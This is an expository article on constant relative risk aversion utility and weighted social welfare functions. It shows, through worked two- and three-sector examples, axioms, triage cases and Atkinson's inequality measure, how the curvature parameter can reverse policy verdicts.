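# CRRA utility and social welfare across unequal sectors: how the curvature parameter changes the verdict

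## The CRRA family, its logarithmic limit and the weighted sum over sectors

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility is a family of functions that economists use to measure how well off a person is from their consumption. A single parameter, γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The family is also called isoelastic or power utility, and many authors write γ as η, μ, θ, σ or λ. A weighted sum of these utilities over the groups in a society is one of the most common definitions of social welfare in economics.

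Economists need such a definition because most policies have losers. A policy may make one sector richer and another poorer, where a sector is any group the analyst treats as one unit, such as an industry, a region, an income class or a country. The policy passes conventional cost-benefit analysis if the total gains, measured in money, exceed the total losses. Adler (2013), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, gives the example of a rule that reduces pollution. People on high incomes are willing to pay a lot for cleaner air, while poorer consumers and workers face higher prices or lower wages and would rather have kept the money. The rule passes as long as the richer group's gain is the larger sum, however poor the losers are.

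The alternative needs three ideas. Utility is a number for a person's wellbeing. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and economists commonly assume that it diminishes. As Hammitt (2026) explains in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, this means that a fixed addition to income adds more to wellbeing when income is low than when it is high. A social welfare function is a rule that assigns a number to each distribution of consumption or wellbeing so that an analyst can rank them. Adler traces this idea to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who developed it from 1938 onwards, and James Mirrlees later built the theory of optimal taxation on it.

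### Utility and marginal utility

For positive consumption c and a curvature parameter γ of zero or more, CRRA utility is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ) if γ ≠ 1

u(c) = ln c if γ = 1

which is the form that Rao (2020), in *Utility Theory*, teaches at Stanford. Differentiating removes the constant and cancels the 1−γ, and leaves a very simple marginal utility:

u′(c) = c^(−γ)

If one person consumes twice as much as another, their marginal utility is half the other's at γ = 1 and a quarter at γ = 2.

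The name of the family comes from the study of gambles. Relative risk aversion is the quantity −c·u″(c)/u′(c), and it governs what share of their wealth people would give up to avoid a small gamble whose stakes are a percentage of that wealth. The second derivative here is u″(c) = −γc^(−γ−1), so

−c·u″(c)/u′(c) = c·γc^(−γ−1)/c^(−γ) = γ

at every level of consumption. Take an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent of everything one has. Someone with γ = 2 would pay exactly 1 per cent of their wealth to escape it, whether that wealth is ten thousand pounds or ten million. With γ = 1 the payment is about half a per cent.

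The parameter γ also has a meaning when there is no risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury on its rules for appraising public projects, describes γ as the percentage by which the marginal value of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent.

No other family has this property. If −c·u″(c)/u′(c) equals γ everywhere, the logarithm of marginal utility is linear in the logarithm of consumption, with slope −γ, so marginal utility is a positive constant times c^(−γ). Integrating gives the CRRA formula, up to that constant and a constant of integration, which only set the unit and zero point of the utility scale. So if a 1 per cent rise in consumption should lower marginal utility by the same percentage for the destitute and the wealthy, the utility function must be CRRA, and only γ remains to be chosen.

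### The logarithm at γ = 1

Putting γ = 1 into the general formula gives zero divided by zero. The University of Bonn's *Logarithmic utility is a special case of CRRA utility* (2017) finds the limit with L'Hôpital's rule, by which a fraction whose numerator and denominator both go to zero has the same limit as the ratio of their derivatives. Since c^(1−γ) equals e^((1−γ) ln c), the derivative of the numerator with respect to γ is −ln c · e^((1−γ) ln c), and that of the denominator is −1. Their ratio is ln c · e^((1−γ) ln c), which approaches ln c as γ approaches 1. For c = 2, the formula approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, from both sides, giving 0.718 at γ = 0.9, 0.696 at γ = 0.99, 0.691 at γ = 1.01 and 0.670 at γ = 1.1.

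The limit depends on the "−1" in the formula. Without it, the top of the fraction goes to 1 while the bottom goes to zero, so utility goes to plus infinity as γ approaches 1 from below and to minus infinity as γ approaches 1 from above. Many texts still leave the "−1" out and state the logarithmic case separately, as the University of Oslo's *CRRA-utility* (2013) does. This is harmless for most purposes because it adds the same number, 1/(1−γ), to everyone's utility. If the same people exist under both policies being compared, both totals change by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

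The constant starts to matter when a policy changes the size of the population and the analyst adds up everyone's utility. An extra person then adds u(c) to the total, and the sign of u(c) depends on the constant. With the "−1", utility is zero at a consumption of one unit, so a person on half a unit lowers the total and a person on two units raises it. But one unit could be a pound a day or a thousand pounds a year, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. Without the "−1", and with γ above 1, utility is negative at every level of consumption, so each additional person lowers the total. Comparing populations of different sizes therefore requires a separate argument about which level of consumption should count as zero utility. Adler keeps the population fixed and sets aside cases where its size varies.

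### Adding up the sectors

Let c_i be consumption per person in sector i and w_i a fixed sector weight. Social welfare is

W = Σ w_i u(c_i)

Each sector is usually weighted by its share of the population, so everyone counts equally and W is the average utility in the society. Freeman and Groom write the same sum over individuals, with an arbitrary positive weight on each.

One reason to add utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Freeman and Groom review. If individuals rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, whoever judges on behalf of society does so too, and the social ranking follows individual preferences in line with the Pareto principle, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not fix the weights or the curvature of the utilities. Another reason is practical. A sector that a policy does not affect contributes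 the same amount to the sum before and after, so it drops out of the comparison. An analyst of fishing quotas, for example, needs no figures for bank clerks. Adler regards this as a huge advantage in policy work.

The sum assumes that utilities in different sectors are on the same scale. In Adler's example, a policy raises Jim's utility from 10 to 11 and lowers Sue's from 30 to 25, so the total falls from 40 to 36. If all of Jim's utilities are multiplied by 20 and all of Sue's by 2, each of them still ranks the two outcomes as before, but the total now rises from 260 to 270. Multiplying Jim's utilities by 20 has the same effect on the sum as giving him a weight of 20, so choosing sector weights always involves choosing how to compare people. Using one function u for everybody, with population shares as weights, means assuming that two people with equal consumption gain equally from another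 pound. Hammitt argues that no objective method can establish such comparisons, at least where wellbeing means satisfied preferences or felt experience, and that they have to rest on judgement. Health, leisure and surroundings also differ between sectors. Adler finds weights that depend on consumption alone justified only if the people affected are much alike in these respects, or if such things add to utility without changing the value of money.

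With the sum in place, one can ask what a pound is worth in each sector. Give one pound to sector i and divide it equally among its n_i members. Each receives 1/n_i pounds, average utility in the sector rises by c_i^(−γ)/n_i, and social welfare rises by

(w_i/n_i) · c_i^(−γ)

This is the sector's marginal social weight. The first factor is the sector weight per person. When the sector weights are population shares it is the same for every sector, and the differences come from c_i^(−γ) alone. (Multiplying c_i^(−γ) by w_i itself gives the value of a pound for each member of the sector, which is a much larger sum of money in a populous sector than in a small one.)

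The rate of exchange between two sectors follows at once. Take one pound from sector j, and ask how much sector i must receive for W to stay where it was. With equal weights per person, the answer is

(c_i/c_j)^γ pounds

If sector i is half as rich as sector j, the sum is 50 pence at γ = 1 and 25 pence at γ = 2. The University of Oslo note derives the same ratio for two goods and adds that 1/γ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Greater curvature therefore makes one sector's consumption a worse substitute for another's.

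Freeman and Groom suggest using this rate to test whether a value of γ is acceptable. They borrow a thought experiment from the economist Arthur Okun, in which a government carries money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and the leak is the money wasted in the transfer. They ask how much can leak before the transfer does more harm than good. The table gives their answers for γ from 1 to 2 when the richer person consumes twice as much as the poorer one, along with other values from the same formulas.

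| γ | Value of £1 to a person twice as rich (£1 to the poorer person = 1) | Largest acceptable leak | Value of £1 to a person ten times as rich | Value of a 1% gain to a person twice as rich (1% to the poorer person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 29% | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.03 | 0.71 |
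| 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Choosing a curvature parameter of 2 instead of 1 changes the relative value of a pound by a factor of only two when one person is twice as rich as the other, but by a factor of ten when the gap is tenfold. Comparisons between countries can easily involve gaps of that size.

Evaluating a small policy requires only multiplying each sector's monetary gain or loss by its marginal social weight and adding the results. Only the ratios between the weights matter, as Hammitt notes, so analysts usually state them relative to a reference income. With mean consumption as the reference, a person's distributional weight is the ratio of mean consumption to their own, raised to the power γ. Because the weights depend on γ, the ranking of two policies can reverse at some value of γ, called a reversal point.

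This test makes two approximations. The first is that the weights are correct only for small changes. For large ones, Hammitt explains, the analyst needs the average marginal utility over the whole change. At γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption from 10 to 20 raises utility by 0.69, but the weight at the starting point (0.1 per unit) gives 1. Halving it from 10 to 5 lowers utility by 0.69, but the same weight gives 0.5. The starting weight therefore overstates large gains and understates large losses. The second approximation is to treat a sector as one person with its mean consumption. Suppose a sector consists of two people who consume 5 and 15. At γ = 1 their marginal utilities are 0.2 and 0.067, which average 0.133, but marginal utility at their mean consumption of 10 is 0.1. A pound that they share equally is worth a third more than the sector's mean consumption implies. Freeman and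 Groom conclude that the right weight for a group depends on who in it receives the money.

If a planner can divide a fixed total among people without losing any of it, the planner should move money until every marginal social weight is equal. When each person has the same weight in the sum, this means equal consumption, whether γ is 0.1 or 10. γ matters when redistribution reduces the total, because it determines how much consumption is worth giving up to move closer to equality. When people have different weights, the best division itself depends on γ. Freeman and Groom's solution makes consumption proportional to the weight raised to the power 1/γ, so a person with double weight should get twice as much as others at γ = 1 and about 1.4 times as much at γ = 2.

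### Why γ = 1 is a dividing line

The last column of the table measures gains in percentages instead of pounds. A 1 per cent gain is 0.01·c pounds, and each pound is worth c^(−γ), so the gain is worth 0.01·c^(1−γ) per person. At γ = 1 consumption cancels, so a 1 per cent gain counts the same for a cleaner as for a banker. The banker gains more pounds, but the lower value of each pound exactly offsets this. When γ is above 1, the percentage gain counts for more in the poorer sector, and when γ is below 1, it counts for more in the richer one.

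When γ is between 0 and 1, an extra pound adds more to welfare if it goes to a poor person than to a rich one, but a 1 per cent rise in consumption adds more if it goes to the rich person. The second comparison matters because wages, prices and growth tend to move in percentages. If a reform raises consumption by 1 per cent in a rich region and lowers it by 1 per cent in an equally populous poor one, it increases total welfare when γ is 0.5.

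*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) expresses a single worldwide carbon price as a weighted average of the prices that different regions would prefer. With CRRA utility, each region's weight is approximately its population times c^(1−γ). At γ = 0 the weight is proportional to the region's total resources, and at γ = 1 it is proportional to its population. Above γ = 1, a person in a poor region has more weight than a person in a rich one.

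The value 1 also separates utilities with a ceiling from utilities without one. For γ above 1 the formula becomes

u(c) = 1/(γ−1) − c^(1−γ)/(γ−1)

and the second term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Utility can never exceed 1/(γ−1), which is 2 at γ = 1.5 and 1 at γ = 2. At γ = 1 and below, utility grows without limit, if slowly. The situation near zero consumption is the mirror image: utility falls without limit when γ is 1 or more and stops at −1/(1−γ) when γ is less than 1. No member of the family is bounded on both sides. Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, points out that this creates problems for dynamic programming, a standard technique for solving models of choice over time, and constructs a bounded substitute.

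A ceiling on utility limits how large a loss any gain can offset. Suppose a poor person consumes 1 unit and a rich person 10, with equal weights, and a policy cuts the poor person's consumption by 9.1 per cent, to 0.909. How far must the rich person's consumption rise to offset the loss?

- At γ = 0, to 10.09.
- At γ = 0.5, to 10.3.
- At γ = 1, to 11.
- At γ = 1.5, to about 14.
- At γ = 2, no finite amount is enough.

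In the last case, the rich person's utility is already 0.9, against an upper limit of 1, and the poor person loses 0.1. Utility approaches 1 as consumption grows but never reaches it, so no finite gain in the rich person's consumption can offset that loss. Whether γ is above or below 1 therefore matters most when the comparison is between a very large possible gain and a moderate loss.

### The two extremes, and what singles out the family

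At γ = 0 utility is linear, c − 1. With population shares as weights, W then ranks distributions by total consumption, and an extra pound counts the same whichever sector receives it. Conventional cost-benefit analysis corresponds to this case. Within the CRRA family it is one value of γ among others, although it is often presented as free of judgements about distribution.

As γ grows towards infinity, only the poorest sector matters. A pound in a sector with half the consumption of another is worth twice as much at γ = 1, about a thousand times as much at γ = 10 and about a million times as much at γ = 20. This ratio eventually outweighs any fixed sector weights, so they also cease to matter in the limit. Freeman and Groom connect this limit with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. Adler describes the limiting rule more exactly as leximin, which compares the worst-off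 people under each policy and, if they tie, the next worst off, and so on. Under leximin, a small gain to one person outweighs any loss to better-off people, as long as that person remains worse off than they are. Adler therefore calls the rule absolutist.

Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018), in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities*, write the family in another form common in economics, (Σ u_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), where u_i is the utility of person i and ρ corresponds to 1−γ. With consumption in place of u_i and population shares as weights, this is the equally distributed equivalent that Anthony Atkinson used to compare inequality between countries. It ranks distributions in the same order as the sum W. In the limit ρ → 0, which corresponds to γ = 1, it ranks them by the product of the individual amounts, which economists call Nash welfare. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the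 logarithms of the individual amounts.

Goel and colleagues also list six conditions that only this family satisfies:

- A gain to one person, with no loss to others, is an improvement.
- It does not matter which person holds which position.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps.
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it.
- Other things being equal, a more even distribution is better.
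- Multiplying everyone's amount by the same factor leaves the ranking as it was.

The max-min rule fails the first condition because it depends only on the lowest amount, so a gain to anyone but the worst off does not change its result. Sector weights that differ from population shares violate the second condition.

The last condition turns a general sum into a sum of powers or logarithms, and it is the most open to doubt. It is attractive because a ranking should not depend on whether the figures are in pounds or pence. But it also means that if everyone becomes ten times richer, the percentage trade-offs between rich and poor stay the same. No single γ fits the views of someone who thinks a gap matters more when the poorer side is close to hunger than when both sides are comfortable.

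The curvature may describe how a person's own utility rises more slowly as consumption grows, how strongly a person dislikes risk, or how strongly a society objects to inequality. Adler warns that aversion to risk and aversion to inequality are different things, though they share a formula. Hammitt rejects inferring the marginal utility of income from attitudes to risk. A planner can also apply curvature to wellbeing itself, and Oparina (2026) reports a median value of 0.48 for this curvature among the British public.

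## Two-sector and three-sector examples: where the verdict reverses

In a hypothetical society of two sectors with equal populations and equal weights, people in the richer sector consume 100 each and people in the poorer one consume 25. A reform would raise consumption per person to 130 in the richer sector and lower it to 22 in the poorer one. The richer sector gains 30 per person and the poorer one loses 3, so the reform easily passes a conventional cost-benefit test.

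At γ = 1 utility is the logarithm, and the two changes add up to

ln(130/100) + ln(22/25) = 0.26 − 0.13 = 0.13

so welfare rises. At γ = 2 utility is 1 − 1/c. The richer sector gains 1/100 − 1/130 = 0.0023 and the poorer one loses 1/22 − 1/25 = 0.0055, so welfare falls.

Utility has a different unit at each value of γ, so these totals do not show how good or bad the reform is. We can measure this with the equally distributed equivalent, the consumption level that would give the same welfare if everyone had it. With weights that sum to one, it equals (Σ w_i c_i^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)), or the weighted geometric mean at γ = 1.

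| γ | Equally distributed equivalent before | After | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 76.0 | rises |
| 1 | 50.0 | 53.5 | rises |
| 1.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 | rises |
| 1.5 | 44.4 | 44.2 | falls |
| 2 | 40.0 | 37.6 | falls |

The reversal point solves

100^(1−γ) + 25^(1−γ) = 130^(1−γ) + 22^(1−γ)

At γ = 1 both sides equal 2 whatever the incomes are, so that solution is meaningless. The other solution, found numerically, is about 1.455.

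Official values are close to this point, at 1.25 and 1.3 in Britain and 1.4 in the American guidance of 2023. The reform passes at all three and fails at 1.5. Moving from 1.4 to 1.5 only raises the value of a pound in the poorer sector from seven to eight times its value in the richer one, and few people have moral views precise enough to choose between those ratios. But the loss from wrongly approving the reform is small when the right value is near the reversal point. It is equivalent to 0.6 per cent of everyone's consumption if the right value is 1.5, compared with 6 per cent if it is 2.

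The verdict depends as much on the forecast as on γ. If the poorer sector fell to 20 instead of 22, the reversal point would drop to about 1.1, and the reform would fail at every official value of γ.

### Weights fixed at the starting incomes

Now apply the shortcut of multiplying each sector's gain or loss by its marginal social weight at the starting incomes. Since 100/25 = 4, a pound in the poorer sector is worth 4^γ pounds in the richer one, and the reform passes if

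30 > 3 × 4^γ

which means 4^γ < 10, or γ < ln 10/ln 4 = 1.66.

So for any γ between 1.455 and 1.66, the shortcut shows a net gain from a reform that lowers welfare. At γ = 1.5, it gives the richer sector's gain as 30 × 100^(−1.5) = 0.030 and the poorer sector's loss as 3 × 25^(−1.5) = 0.024. In exact utility terms, the gain is 0.0246 and the loss is 0.0264. The starting weights overstate the gain and understate the loss, as they do for any large change.

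Both errors favour the reform, as they would any policy when γ is above zero, because marginal utility diminishes. Weights taken at the final incomes err in the opposite direction and put the reversal at ln 10/ln(130/22) = 1.30. A policy that fails with starting weights therefore lowers welfare, and one that passes with final weights raises it. Only policies that pass with starting weights but fail with final weights need the full utility function, or the average marginal utility over the change, which Hammitt recommends. Weights at the midpoint incomes, 115 and 23.5, are a simple approximation to that average and put the reversal at 1.45.

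The shortcut works well for small changes. For a reform one tenth the size, from (100, 25) to (103, 24.7), the true reversal point is 1.64, and the starting weights still give 1.66.

### Three sectors and two reversals

In the two-sector example, raising γ can only turn approval into rejection, but with a third sector it can also turn rejection into approval. Suppose three equally weighted sectors consume 100, 50 and 10, and a policy moves them to 125 (up 25 per cent), 35 (down 30 per cent) and 10.5 (up 5 per cent). The table gives the top and bottom sectors' utility gains as multiples of the middle sector's utility loss, so the policy raises welfare when the two multiples add up to more than 1.

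| γ | Gain to the top sector | Gain to the bottom sector | Sum | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.03 | 1.70 | rises |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 1.09 | rises |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.76 | falls |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 | falls |
| 3 | 0.09 | 2.23 | 2.32 | rises |

The verdict reverses at γ of about 0.61 and again at about 2.28. Below 0.61, the policy passes because the top sector gains so much money. Between the two values, that gain counts for less and the middle sector's loss outweighs it, so the policy fails. Above 2.28, the policy passes again because the middle sector is too well off for its loss of fifteen units to outweigh the poorest sector's gain of half a unit. Raising γ shifts relative weight toward poorer sectors, so the verdict depends on whether the sectors given the most weight gain or lose.

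The last row of the table may surprise people who favour a high γ because they object to inequality. The policy reduces the poorest sector's share of total consumption from 6.3 to 6.2 per cent, and the combined share of the two poorer sectors from 38 to 27 per cent. Measured by shares, the new distribution is plainly more unequal. Welfare can still be higher under the policy at γ = 3, even though γ is known as inequality aversion, because welfare then depends mostly on how much the poorest have, and they have slightly more. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (2019) explains that rankings based on inequality alone can also reverse when a policy adds inequality among the lowest incomes and reduces it among higher ones.

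There is a limit to how often a verdict can reverse, and one can find it without computing any utilities. List all the consumption levels from lowest to highest, and mark each with a minus if it belongs to the old distribution and a plus if it belongs to the new one. The two-sector reform gives

22 (+), 25 (−), 100 (−), 130 (+)

with two changes of sign. The three-sector policy gives

10 (−), 10.5 (+), 35 (+), 50 (−), 100 (−), 125 (+)

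with three. With equal weights, the number of reversal points is at most the number of sign changes minus one. So the first case has no reversal besides the one at 1.455, and the second has no more than two.

The rule behind this goes back to Descartes' bound on the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the sign changes in its coefficients. Anari (2026), in *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials*, proves a version in which the exponents can be any real numbers. It applies here because c^(1−γ) equals t^(ln c) with t = e^(1−γ), so the difference between the two distributions becomes a sum of powers of t. The proof is by induction. Dividing by the lowest power turns the first term into a constant, and differentiating removes it. A function's derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so restoring each term adds at most one zero, and only if the term brings a change of sign.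 The "minus one" comes from the meaningless solution at γ = 1. Two equally weighted sectors never produce more than one reversal.

### Dividing a fixed total

In these examples the planner chooses between two given distributions. For a planner who can divide a fixed total C in any way, Freeman and Groom's rule makes consumption proportional to the weight on each person, w_i, raised to the power 1/γ. It follows from setting every marginal social weight w_i c_i^(−γ) equal to the same number λ. Solving for consumption gives c_i = (w_i/λ)^(1/γ), and because the amounts must add up to C,

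c_i = C · w_i^(1/γ) / Σ_j w_j^(1/γ)

If one of two people has twice the weight of the other, the ratio of their shares is 4 to 1 at γ = 0.5, 2 to 1 at γ = 1, and 1.41 to 1 at γ = 2. Near γ = 0, the person with more weight gets almost everything. The ratio shrinks as γ rises because marginal utility falls faster with consumption, so less extra consumption is needed to offset the double weight.

Someone might favour a particular group, such as a region that governments have long neglected, by giving it extra weight. If they also raise γ out of concern for the poor in general, they shrink the advantage that the extra weight gives the region.

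The choice depends on what people are dividing. In an example from Moulin's textbook *Cardinal Welfarism*, people share a room with one radio and five stations. Each person likes only one station, and a manager must divide the day among the stations. Each station's weight is its number of fans, because all of them enjoy it at once. At γ = 0, the most popular station plays all day. At γ = 1, each station's time is proportional to its number of fans, as if each listener controlled the radio for an equal part of the day. As γ grows without limit, each station's share approaches a fifth of the day.

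Moulin finds the proportional answer appealing for music but not for every problem with the same structure. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks nobody would hesitate to choose the fullest boat. If the listeners are far from home and each station carries the news of one town, he prefers equal time. He changes the curvature between music and news because music is a matter of taste, while news from home meets a need.

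### Sectors with different curvature

We have so far assumed one γ for everybody, which is unrealistic if curvature describes people's own attitudes to risk. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) cites evidence that risk aversion varies substantially across the population. But giving each sector its own γ in the standard formula has an odd consequence.

Suppose people in sectors A and B both consume £20,000 a year. Sector A has γ = 1 and sector B has γ = 2, so welfare is ln a + 1 − 1/b, where a and b are consumption per person in each sector. A policy moves £2,000 per person from B to A. Measured in thousands of pounds, A goes from 20 to 22 and B from 20 to 18. A gains ln 1.1 = 0.095 and B loses 1/18 − 1/20 = 0.006, so the policy raises welfare. Measured in hundreds of thousands, A goes from 0.2 to 0.22 and B from 0.2 to 0.18. A still gains 0.095, but B now loses 1/0.18 − 1/0.2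 = 0.556, so the policy lowers welfare.

Changing the unit of money multiplies all consumption by a factor k, and so multiplies marginal utility by k^(−γ). If everyone has the same γ, this factor cancels when sectors are compared. If γ differs between sectors, changing the unit also changes the weight of one sector against another, even though real consumption is the same. An analyst who lets γ vary must therefore decide how to put the different utility functions on a common scale.

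One old proposal sets everyone's utility to 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. Fleurbaey and Zuber object that income has no best level. A variant sets utility to 1 at the poverty line, but then a very risk-averse person just below the line can have a weaker claim on an extra pound than a less risk-averse person just above it.

Their own proposal is to give everyone the same level and the same slope of utility at a poverty line z:

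(u_i(c) − u_i(z)) / u_i′(z)

For CRRA utility this simplifies to z · ((c/z)^(1−γ_i) − 1)/(1−γ_i). The analyst measures consumption in multiples of the poverty line and then uses the ordinary formula. In the example with sectors A and B, counting in thousands amounts to a poverty line of £1,000, and counting in hundreds of thousands to one of £100,000, so the choice of unit is a judgement about who is poor.

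Once everyone's utility has the same slope at the poverty line, an extra pound for anyone below the line is worth more than one for anyone above it, whatever their curvature. If a pound at the line is worth 1, an extra pound for someone on half the line is worth 2 at γ = 1 and 4 at γ = 2, while for someone on twice the line it is worth 0.5 and 0.25. Greater risk aversion therefore strengthens a person's claim below the line and weakens it above it.

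Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, if nobody enjoys risk, a planner who accepts Harsanyi's framework and two principles must use this equal slope. The first is the Pareto principle, applied to risky prospects. The second is that moving money from someone above the line to someone below it never lowers welfare, provided neither crosses the line. Requiring every transfer from a richer to a poorer person to count as an improvement would contradict the Pareto principle whenever people's utility functions really differ. A second theorem also fixes the levels of utility, which gives the zero point needed to compare populations of different sizes. It assumes that adding a person at some critical level of consumption is neutral when everyone else is at that level too, and that a society facing a shared risk is worse off if its members are more risk-averse. The critical level is then also the poverty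 line.

Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that their proposal can be harsh on sick people above the poverty line. Some evidence suggests that illness makes people more risk-averse. If so, these people have a lower marginal utility of money, and the rule would insure them only partly against their medical expenses, so they would lose other consumption on top of suffering from the illness. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that any utilitarian rule would do the same at high incomes with utility functions like these. They do not claim that their scale is unquestionably the best one.

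### The axioms behind a single γ

The problem of units disappears with a common γ, which is closely related to why economists use the CRRA family. Four of the conditions that Goel and colleagues list matter most, and Moulin's chapter shows what each contributes.

For a continuous ranking that also improves whenever one person gains and nobody loses, separability (people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it) implies that welfare is a sum. Symmetry (it does not matter who has which amount) makes every term the same function g:

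W = Σ g(c_i)

So far, g could be any increasing function. An extra pound for someone on a adds g′(a)/g′(b) times as much to welfare as an extra pound for someone on b. Independence of scale requires this ratio to stay the same when a and b are both multiplied by k, so g′(ka)/g′(a) can depend only on k. The only continuous functions with this property are powers, so g′(c) is a constant times c^(−γ).

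So far, γ could be negative. At γ = −1, welfare is a sum of squares, so if two people share 20 units, welfare is highest when one of them gets all 20, since 20² is more than 10² + 10². The Pigou-Dalton principle rules this out by requiring that a transfer which narrows the gap between two people, with nothing lost on the way, never lowers welfare. This leaves γ ≥ 0, but the four axioms don't determine whether γ should be, for example, 0.5 or 5.

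Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adjusts the symmetry axiom for sectors of different sizes, so that welfare stays the same if groups exchange their amounts and weights together. With population shares as weights, splitting a sector into two equally well-off halves also leaves welfare unchanged, which is useful when the boundaries of an industry or a region are arbitrary. Cousins also requires that doubling everyone's amount doubles the welfare figure, and that the figure is 1 if everyone has 1. Together with the other axioms, these two conditions single out the equally distributed equivalent.

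Stronger axioms can fix γ. Moulin points out that γ = 1 is the only case in which the ranking stays the same when one person's scale changes and everyone else's does not. Under logarithms, multiplying one sector's figures by a constant adds the same amount to welfare before and after a policy. An analyst could therefore record each sector's consumption in a different currency and rank policies without knowing the exchange rates. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) also derives the logarithm, but for a planner who dislikes inequality of opportunity. In that framework, scale invariance and one other standard axiom imply that the utility of income must be logarithmic, which leaves the strength of the planner's dislike as the only free parameter. These results are as convincing as their axioms, and someone who prefers γ = 2 has a reason to reject one of those axioms.

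### Triage and independence of scale

Independence of scale implies that the reform from (100, 25) to (130, 22) has the same reversal point in a society a hundred times poorer. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reject this kind of invariance because medical priorities change in emergencies. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but many crisis guidelines tell them to treat the patients most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, for example, direct scarce ventilators to the patients they are most likely to save.

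Suppose two patients have survival chances of 10 and 50 per cent, and a single ventilator would double the chance of whichever patient receives it. Giving it to the weaker patient leads to chances of 20 and 50 per cent, while giving it to the stronger one leads to 10 and 100 per cent. If the planner applies CRRA utility to survival chances, the two options tie at γ = 1, because doubling either patient's chance adds the same utility. The planner favours the stronger patient when γ is below 1 and the weaker one when it is above 1. Halving all the chances doesn't change these choices, so a fixed γ cannot reproduce a switch from favouring one patient to favouring the other as conditions worsen in proportion for both.

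A simple threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the planner maximises average survival in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and the lowest chance of survival when welfare is above 0.4. Maximising the average gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces an average of 0.55, which is above the threshold, so the planner should have maximised the lowest chance. But maximising the lowest chance produces 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the planner should have maximised the average.

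Echenique and colleagues remove the contradiction by requiring the level of welfare that selects the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the average and the minimum, with v itself as the weight on the minimum:

v = (1 − v) · average + v · minimum

which gives v = average/(1 + average − minimum). When things go badly, v is low and the average dominates. When they go well, the minimum does. Compare survival chances of 100 and 20 per cent with 45 per cent for each patient. The unequal pair scores 0.43 and the equal pair 0.45, so equality wins. Now halve everything. The unequal pair (50 and 10 per cent) scores 0.25 and the equal pair 0.225, so equality loses. Under CRRA both scores would simply halve.

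They then apply the formula to a whole hospital, with the same survival chances and enough ventilators for half the patients. The best policy treats the weak first if they make up less than 18.75 per cent of all patients, and the strong first otherwise. With ventilators for only a fifth of the patients, the threshold falls to 15 per cent.

The objection to independence of scale has so far concerned survival chances, but the same paper gives examples about money that point in the opposite direction. When Indonesia's economy collapsed in 1997, the government directed scholarships to the poorest pupils. Many people might also prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000. With every figure doubled, they might prefer the unequal pair, $190,000 and $50,000, to two incomes of $100,000, because nobody is then close to poverty. CRRA must rank the pairs the same way in both choices.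 The unequal pair ranks higher if γ is below about 0.88, and the equal pair ranks higher if γ is above that. In these examples, aversion to inequality falls as people become better off, while in triage it rises. Echenique and colleagues prove that a ranking which satisfies both patterns is independent of scale, and they provide a separate version of their formula for each pattern.

For incomes, a simpler fix that keeps welfare a sum is to subtract a subsistence amount s from everyone's consumption before applying the formula. Relative curvature is then γc/(c − s), which is very high near subsistence and approaches γ as consumption grows. With γ = 0.5 and s = $20,000, the equal pair has higher welfare in the first comparison, and the unequal pair does in the second. The drawbacks are that this adds a second parameter and that the formula does not work for anyone whose consumption is below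 s.

The triage formula has a more serious drawback because it is not separable. Suppose the two patients start with survival chances of 40 and 50 per cent, and the ventilator again doubles either one. The weaker patient gets it, because treating that patient scores 0.57 and treating the stronger one scores 0.54. Now add a third patient, whose chance is 10 per cent whichever of the other two is treated. The minimum is then 0.1 in both cases, so the average decides and the ventilator goes to the stronger patient. That may be the intended result of hospital crisis rules, under which doctors are supposed to consider the whole community. In economic policy, it would mean that a verdict on fishing quotas could depend on how bank clerks are doing.

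## Atkinson's 1970 ranking of countries by inequality

Before 1970, economists usually measured inequality with formulas from statistics. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has all of it. Another is the standard deviation of the logarithm of income. Each of these formulas implicitly contains a judgement about whose income matters most. *On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970) proposed a measure that makes this judgement explicit, as a value of γ.

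The Gini coefficient contains a value judgement based on rank. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) explains that the coefficient corresponds to a welfare function that weights each income by its position, counting from the top. In a population of a million, an extra pound for the poorest person counts a million times as much as one for the richest, whatever the gap between their incomes. The effect of a transfer therefore depends on how many people rank between the giver and the receiver, so the Gini responds most to transfers in the crowded middle of the distribution.

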